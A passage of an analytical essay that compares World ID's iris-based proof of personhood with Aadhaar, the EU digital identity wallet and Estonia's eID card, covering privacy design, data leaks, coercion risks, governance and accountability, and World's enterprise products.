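States largely avoid the problem because their registers don't depend on consent. The GDPR allows a public body to refuse erasure when the law requires it to keep the data, so a German who deletes a wallet app remains in the population register. India lets people who enrolled as children cancel their Aadhaar when they turn 18, but gives other residents no general right to leave. These rules preserve uniqueness by denying people the choice to leave, which World is supposed to offer because it relies on consent.

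### What state systems store and reveal

UIDAI keeps everything it collects at enrolment in a central repository. It also logs which organisation requested each authentication and when. The law forbids UIDAI to record the purpose, but a series of requests from a cancer hospital would suggest that the person is being treated there. India's Supreme Court cut the time UIDAI may keep these logs from five years to six months.

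Aadhaar holders have several ways to reveal less:

- A masked Aadhaar shows only the last four digits of the number.
- A virtual ID is a temporary 16-digit number that the holder can replace.
- The 2026 app can share selected details through a QR code, so a hotel doesn't need a photocopy of the whole document.

UIDAI also gives some organisations a token in place of the Aadhaar number. The token differs between organisations, much like a German pseudonym, but UIDAI can link the tokens because it creates them. Banks and certain other bodies still receive the full number.

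The EU wallet is designed to reveal only the facts a service needs, which is called selective disclosure. The issuer scrambles each field separately and signs the whole list, and the wallet unlocks only the fields its holder wants to show.

If Maria presents the same signed list to two shops, both receive the same signature and can use it to link her visits. In 2024, a group of cryptographers told the European Commission that this design couldn't provide the unlinkability the EU regulation calls for. They recommended anonymous credentials, which produce a new proof each time.

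The wallet designers' intermediate solution is to issue a batch of attestations and use each only once, so two shops comparing records would find nothing in common. An issuer that kept copies of the signatures could still help a shop identify its customer. Anonymous credentials protect against both kinds of tracking, but governments would have to certify newer cryptography and get it working on ordinary phones.

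The German eID card's chip calculates each pseudonym from a secret on the card and a key belonging to the service. The issuing office takes no part in the login, so it doesn't collect a list of the sites someone visits. This protection applies only when a service asks for a pseudonym. A bank entitled to a customer's name and address will receive them, and can compare them with anyone else's records.

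### Where Aadhaar data have leaked

UIDAI maintains that nobody has stolen biometrics from its central repository. The best-known leaks are consistent with that, since they mostly involved other databases that contained Aadhaar numbers. In 2017 researchers at the Centre for Internet and Society estimated that four government websites had exposed 130 to 135 million numbers, many of them alongside bank details. In 2023 a seller offered records of 815 million Indians, including Aadhaar and passport details. Press reports linked the records to a medical research council's Covid testing data.

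A third case came closer to the repository. In January 2018 a reporter for The Tribune, an Indian newspaper, paid 500 rupees (about $8) for a login to a search service that returned the name, address, photograph and phone number for any Aadhaar number entered. UIDAI replied that the biometrics were safe. But the personal details evidently came from UIDAI's own records, through an access route meant for officials, so outside databases were not to blame for every leak.

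Criminals can also get biometrics without accessing UIDAI's servers. In several Indian cases, fraudsters copied fingerprints from property documents, made silicone replicas and used them to withdraw money through Aadhaar-based payments. UIDAI lets people lock their biometrics against such use, but they have to know the option exists.

World's design limits this kind of damage because a website that accepts World ID doesn't receive a permanent number that it could later leak. The website may still collect names and bank details for its own purposes, and World ID doesn't secure those.

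### Coercion and the loss of pseudonyms

In 2023 Buterin, who co-founded the cryptocurrency platform Ethereum, judged that stored iris codes revealed little compared with street cameras. He considered Aadhaar far weaker on privacy than the systems cryptographers were proposing. He worried more about people being forced or paid to hand over an ID.

A zero-knowledge proof establishes that someone holds the right key, but not that they use it willingly. A government could make citizens show its own QR code when they visit an Orb, and so acquire millions of working World IDs. It could do this covertly with a disguised Orb at passport control. Poor people could also register a buyer's code for money. Buterin's partial remedy was to let services identify which Orb had approved an ID, so that they could reject IDs from a compromised device.

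In a second essay, *Does digital ID have risks even if it's ZK-wrapped?* (2025), Buterin argued that a limit of one ID per person threatens anonymity even when the cryptography works perfectly. Many people have several accounts on one site. A teacher might post about education under her own name and about her divorce under another. If the site allows only one account per World ID, she has to give one up. Today she can hide the second account from an employer or a border officer by not mentioning it. If they can make her reveal the secret behind her World ID, they can trace her accounts at every service where she used it.

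A site could allow each person five accounts instead of one, which would still hinder someone running 50,000 bots. Buterin preferred many competing forms of ID, so that people could get a second identity with some effort but couldn't cheaply get thousands. That would weaken the strict uniqueness World is trying to provide.

The same argument applies to state systems. The German card normally gives its holder one pseudonym per site, so a site that required it would leave the teacher with the same choice. An EU wallet could have this effect too if sites used it to limit accounts. Aadhaar and the Estonian card offer less protection because services that use them normally learn who the holder is. An age check that reveals only "over 18" and leaves no lasting pseudonym avoids most of the problem, but it can't stop one person from opening many accounts.

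## Who answers for the system, and is World a private global ID?

Aadhaar, the EU wallet and Estonia's eID card are accountable to courts and elected governments, although India's government launched Aadhaar before parliament passed a law for it. World is accountable to a foundation in the Cayman Islands, whose directors World's users can't remove, and to regulators in the countries where it operates.

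### Aadhaar's late law

India's government created UIDAI by executive order in January 2009, and UIDAI issued its first number in September 2010. The government then introduced a bill to give the agency a legal basis. A parliamentary committee rejected it in December 2011, partly because enrolment had begun without a law, but UIDAI kept issuing numbers. It had issued nearly a billion by the time parliament passed the Aadhaar Act in March 2016, so legislators had little choice about whether to have the registry, though they could still decide how India would use it.

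The government introduced the Aadhaar Act as a money bill, a category meant for taxes and public spending. India's upper house, where the government lacked a majority, can only suggest changes to such a bill. It suggested five, and the lower house rejected all of them on the same day.

In September 2018 the Supreme Court upheld most of the Aadhaar Act by four votes to one. The majority reasoned that Aadhaar served a legitimate aim, getting welfare to the right people, and collected little enough data for its intrusion on privacy to be proportionate. It accepted the act's passage as a money bill because the act mainly concerned benefits the state pays from public funds. But it stopped private companies from demanding Aadhaar under a contract, and struck down rules that made people link the number to their bank accounts and SIM cards.

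Justice D.Y. Chandrachud dissented and would have struck down the whole act. He called its passage as a money bill a "fraud on the Constitution" and objected that UIDAI both ran the system and policed it. He would have given the government a year to pass a new law before it had to destroy the data. The dissent seems right about the money bill. An act that sets up a national authority and defines new crimes does much more than spend public money, and in 2019 the court referred the definition of a money bill to a larger bench.

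The limits on companies didn't last. In 2019 parliament let banks and phone companies use Aadhaar again if the customer volunteered it. In January 2025 the government changed its rules so that private companies in other sectors, such as travel and healthcare, could apply to authenticate people for services in the public interest. A company needs government approval and the holder's consent. The ruling therefore mostly delayed private use of Aadhaar, though each step was public and open to challenge in court.

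### The EU's rules and Estonia's faulty chip

The European Parliament and the member states' governments adopted the EU wallet regulation in early 2024, before any state had delivered a wallet under it. Accredited bodies must certify each wallet, for at most five years, and check it for vulnerabilities every two years. After a serious security breach, the member state must suspend the wallet, and withdraw it if nobody fixes the problem within three months. A national supervisor oversees all this, and disputes can reach the EU's Court of Justice. A state may supervise a wallet that it also provides, which is one weak point.

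Estonia has already had to handle a security failure across most of its ID cards. On 30 August 2017, Czech researchers told the authorities about a flaw in the chips on some 750,000 of them. Each chip holds a private key, which signs documents, and a matching public key, which anyone may see. Working out the private key from the public one should be practically impossible. The faulty chips generated their keys from too narrow a range, so an attacker with tens of thousands of dollars' worth of computing could work out a given card's private key and sign as its owner.

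The prime minister announced the flaw within a week. The state closed its public directory of keys, which made an attack harder, but kept the cards working and went ahead with online voting in October's local elections. It then offered holders a software update and, in early November, suspended the certificates of cards that still had the old keys. It later sued the manufacturer, Gemalto, and settled in 2021 for €2.2 million.

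Officials took a risk by keeping the cards in use for two months, partly because so much of Estonian life depended on them. But voters knew who had made that decision. Estonians could also keep using their cards as physical ID throughout.

### Who controls World

The World Foundation, a non-profit with no owners or shareholders, is formally in charge. According to WorldDAO's *Governance*, a chapter of the launch-era white paper, the foundation manages the token treasury, owns the Orb's patents and decides which Orbs may join the network. It is also the data controller for Orb sign-ups since the 2023 launch, which means it is legally answerable for the personal data involved.

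Tools for Humanity makes the Orbs and runs World App. Biometric Update's *World rebrand comes with governance shuffle, promise of decentralized ownership* reports that after the project's 2024 rebrand, the company asked to be called a "contributor" rather than the parent company. The Foundation then had four directors: Chris Waclawek, Phillip Sippl, Pascal Weinberger and an unnamed professional director based in the Cayman Islands. Fortune (2023) found that two of the three directors at the time were early Tools for Humanity employees. The Foundation and Tools for Humanity are legally separate, but the Foundation would struggle to overrule the company that makes all its Orbs.

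World promises to hand control to its community eventually. The Foundation's documents require the board to make its best efforts to carry out community recommendations, "subject to directors' fiduciary duties and legal requirements", so directors can refuse on those grounds. The community also needs a way to make recommendations, but at launch the white paper described a process for improvement proposals as "currently being created" and due to open soon. The 2025 edition used the same wording.

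The white paper defends a slow handover, arguing that voting systems need testing, that few people tend to take part, and that a badly planned handover would itself be a failure. These are fair points, but a timetable would make them more persuasive.

It also leaves open how token holders and World ID holders would share power. Voting by token favours whoever can afford the most WLD. One vote per World ID would be more democratic, but only if people kept control of their IDs. In Idena, a smaller proof-of-personhood network launched in 2019, "puppeteers" paid participants for access to their secret keys and came to control pools of accounts.

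World has gone further in sharing the technical work. Outside organisations, including universities, run the computers that compare iris codes, but they have no say over where Orbs go or what people receive for a scan. Buterin warned in 2023 that a dishonest Orb maker could create any number of fake identities, and this risk remains serious while one company makes all the Orbs.

| System | Who authorised it | Who can change its rules | Who can overrule them |
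|---|---|---|---|
| Aadhaar | Government in 2009, parliament in 2016 | Parliament, government, UIDAI | Indian courts |
| EU wallet | European Parliament and member states | EU legislators, with technical rules from the Commission | National courts and the EU's Court of Justice |
| Estonian eID card | Estonian parliament | Parliament and government | Estonian courts |
| World ID | Its founders | World Foundation and Tools for Humanity | Courts and regulators, each in its own territory |

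### Elections or the freedom to refuse

The argument for state systems is that people can challenge them through courts and elections. India's Supreme Court shortened the time UIDAI may keep its logs, and voters can remove a government that mishandles an ID system. But identity policy decides few elections, and a household in Jharkhand that lost its grain couldn't wait for the next one. A state can also make its ID compulsory, using the same power that makes it accountable for the ID.

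States can also use identity data against their critics. Kim Hamilton Duffy, a specialist in decentralised identity, gave a recent American example in a discussion covered by Biometric Update's *World ID, Dock deconstruct decentralized identity model for age of bots*. The Department of Homeland Security had sent hundreds of subpoenas to platforms including Google, Meta and Reddit, demanding the names behind accounts, some of which may have criticised the government. Those companies are private, so private ownership alone offers little protection, and World's better defence is that it doesn't ask for a name.

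People can also refuse World ID, and they can get one without a state's recognition. A stateless adult with a phone and an Orb nearby could enrol, but to get an EU wallet they would need a member state to accept their identity.

Regulators can stop World only within their own borders. Biometric Update's *World ID makes case for enterprise-scale authentication, but some aren’t buying it* lists bans or enforcement in Spain, Germany, Brazil, Hong Kong, Portugal, Kenya and South Korea, and notes that the business kept growing. Kenya's order to erase data did not help an Argentine with the same complaint. The same territorial limits also prevent a hostile government from shutting down the network for everyone else. But a user who dislikes World's rules can usually do little except leave, which is a good safeguard only while nothing important requires the ID.

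### The charge and World's reply

Critics have worried about a private global registry since before World launched. In 2021 Edward Snowden, the former US intelligence contractor, objected that the project was creating a worldwide database of codes that could match people's future iris scans. "Don't catalogue eyeballs," he wrote. Biometric Update later asked who controlled a project that everyone was supposed to own, and found no demonstrable expertise in ethics or governance on the Foundation's board.

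Buterin compared World's approach with Aadhaar on privacy and judged Aadhaar worse. Aadhaar's political history is more useful to World's critics than the privacy comparison. UIDAI built a huge registry before anyone had settled the rules, and its uses then multiplied until people found it hard to manage without Aadhaar. World has also enrolled people before establishing the governance it promised. But India's government could make Aadhaar a condition of receiving food, whereas Tools for Humanity has to persuade other organisations to require World ID.

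Some critics think the project's aims are more commercial. Rainer Rehak, a researcher at Berlin's Weizenbaum Institute, called it "a big project to create a new consumer base for Web3 and crypto products" in a Reuters report from the week after the 2023 launch (CTV News, *Worldcoin says it will allow companies, governments to use its face-scanning ID*).

World replies that it isn't building an identity system. Tiago Sada makes this point when he compares the system to a CAPTCHA. Nick Pickles, the company's chief policy officer, argued in the podcast *How Humans Take Back the Internet From AI Bots* (Bateman and Pickles, 2026) that most online services don't need to know who their users are, only that they are human. He said that asking everyone for government ID would damage the anonymity that free speech online depends on, and might lead a state to open a database of all its citizens to any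 company that wanted to check a document. Pickles expects several solutions to coexist and is content for others to handle identity.

The CAPTCHA comparison understates what World ID does. In Citation Needed's *Worldcoin*, the writer Molly White separates four things an identity project may try to establish: that a user is human, is a unique human, meets some criterion such as a minimum age, or is a specific person. A CAPTCHA addresses only the first. An Orb-level World ID addresses the second, and World's document credentials address the third. Pickles himself explained that a dating app could use World ID to recognise a banned user who returned under a new name. Losing an Orb-level World ID is also more serious than failing a CAPTCHA, because a person can have only one such ID but can retry a CAPTCHA a minute later.

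World ID for Zoom comes close to the fourth. According to Torpey (2026), in *Your Boss May Soon Want to Scan Your Eyes Before Your Next*, it compares the face image from the Orb with a live selfie and with frames from the video call. If all three match, a "Human" badge appears beside the participant. The match ties the face on the screen to a World ID, but somebody still has to know from another source who the person is, as colleagues usually do at work. Jeff John Roberts therefore goes a little too far in Fortune's newsletter *Banking on World's 'proof of humanity'* (2026) when he writes that the badge also signals that people are who they claim to be.

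### Reach and governments

World's ambitions are global, but Biometric Update reported that Tools for Humanity would concentrate on the United States, Britain, Germany, Japan and South Korea, and try to build density in a few cities first. In April Sada told Axios that most people in San Francisco, New York and Los Angeles would soon be within five to ten minutes of an Orb. This plan makes sense for a company selling to American dating apps and banks, but it does little for the people without usable documents whom World cites as a reason it exists.

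Governments have shown little interest in relying on World ID. At the 2023 launch, Ricardo Macieira, then the company's general manager for Europe, said the company wanted to let other organisations use its technology. A coffee shop, for example, could give each person one free coffee without collecting names. Macieira doubted that World would pay a universal basic income itself, but said it would be "very happy" to provide the infrastructure for governments to do so.

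Malaysia went furthest. In August 2024 MIMOS, the government's applied research agency, signed a memorandum with the Foundation, Tools for Humanity and the Malaysian digital services company MYEG. Fintech News Malaysia's *MIMOS Partners with Sam Altman’s Worldcoin to Explore Digital Identity Solutions* (2024) describes plans to integrate World's technology into the country's digital infrastructure, connect World's blockchain to the national one and study whether Malaysia could manufacture Orbs.

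A memorandum commits the parties to very little, and no Malaysian public service appears to have adopted World ID as a result. Malaysia has its own digital identity, MyDigital ID, which MIMOS helped to develop. Biometric Update's *World ID keeps growing with passport credential option* describes a World pilot covering Malaysia, Chile, Colombia and South Korea that let users add a passport to their World ID. The clearest link between World and these states is therefore that World reads their passports.

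### Banks, employers and the cost of refusing

World launched its banking suite at a Las Vegas trade fair in October 2026. FinWave Japan's *World、金融機関向けAIセキュリティ「World ID for banking and finance」を発表* (2026) explains that the suite combines three existing World products: the World ID app, World ID for Zoom and AgentKit, a set of tools for AI agents. World named no bank as a customer, and its partners were still exploring the technology.

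The first design partners for the Zoom product included the investment firms Bain Capital, Pantera Capital and VanEck Funds. Torpey points out that Bain Capital's crypto arm took part in a $135 million sale of WLD in 2025, and that Pantera led a $52.5 million sale in July 2026. These deals give both firms another reason to want World to succeed, so their interest in the product is weaker evidence of demand than an order from a bank with no WLD would be. Zoom offers World ID as one option among several, not as the default, according to The Next Web (2026).

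People don't yet need any of these products to bank, but convenience could make them hard to avoid. At a World event covered by Biometric Update, Tinder's chief product officer, Mark Van Ryswyk, said World ID had cut an age check in Japan from half an hour to two minutes. World plans to charge apps for such checks, so it has good reason to seek services that use them often.

In the near future, pressure is most likely to come from employers. World offers in its sales material to put an Orb in a client's office "so that any employee can verify their World ID", and the financial firms adopting the Zoom badge plan to keep Orbs on site. They have reason to worry about impersonation on video calls. In 2024 an employee of the engineering firm Arup transferred $25.6 million after a video call on which all the other participants were deepfakes.

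Companies can reserve the check for sensitive calls. But a junior analyst whose boss has just used the Orb may not feel free to say no, and once most people on a call have a badge, the person without one looks suspicious. An employee who refuses could be risking their job, which is more serious than missing out on a ticket sale. European data protection authorities generally doubt that employees can freely consent to their employer's use of their data, for much the same reason.

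An employer also has little need for World's most distinctive feature, checking whether someone has enrolled in another country, because it already knows its staff. A company login and a face check would protect most internal calls without an iris registry. World ID makes more sense for calls between firms that don't share a login system, though even there each firm could vouch for its own employees.

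World is therefore not a global ID today. Its reach is small, no government appears to depend on it, and no essential private service is known to require it. Of these signs, the consequences of refusing could change fastest, because an employer can introduce a requirement without a new law or a billion users. If a large bank made customers verify at an Orb, with no alternative, that would be much stronger evidence for the critics than another ten million sign-ups.

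### A design with several issuers

In *Personhood credentials* (August 2024), Steven Adler, Zoë Hitzig, Shrey Jain and colleagues proposed a way to prove personhood without a single global provider. They came from OpenAI, whose chief executive had co-founded World, and from Microsoft, several universities and other organisations. They require that an issuer give each eligible person no more than one credential, and that a website be unable to trace the credential's use elsewhere, even if websites and issuers share their records.

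The issuers could be governments, companies or other bodies, and several would compete. A state might issue credentials to everyone with a tax number, and another issuer might use biometrics. Someone who distrusted one issuer could go to another, and a wrongful rejection would no longer shut a person out everywhere.

The drawback of accepting several issuers is a looser limit on accounts, which Buterin was willing to accept. If a website accepts five issuers, one person can open five accounts, so someone who wanted 50,000 accounts would still need at least 10,000 people to cooperate. That limit is too loose for a vote or a basic income, where a fivefold advantage is serious cheating.

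Several parts of this design now exist. Ajay Patel, head of World ID at Tools for Humanity, describes a protocol with separate roles for issuers, wallets and the services that accept proofs. In 2025, Google released code for proving a person's age without revealing anything else. Duffy prefers Utah's State-Endorsed Digital Identity programme and argues that privacy needs legal protection as well as good engineering.

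No major website yet appears to let people choose between a state's personhood credential and World's to meet the same limit on accounts. Market forces may not produce one, because websites prefer the issuer with the most users, and users prefer the issuer that most websites accept. A new company would have to build its own registry before it could offer either users or acceptance. A state already has a population register, so World's most likely competitor is a government willing to issue a credential without a name on it.
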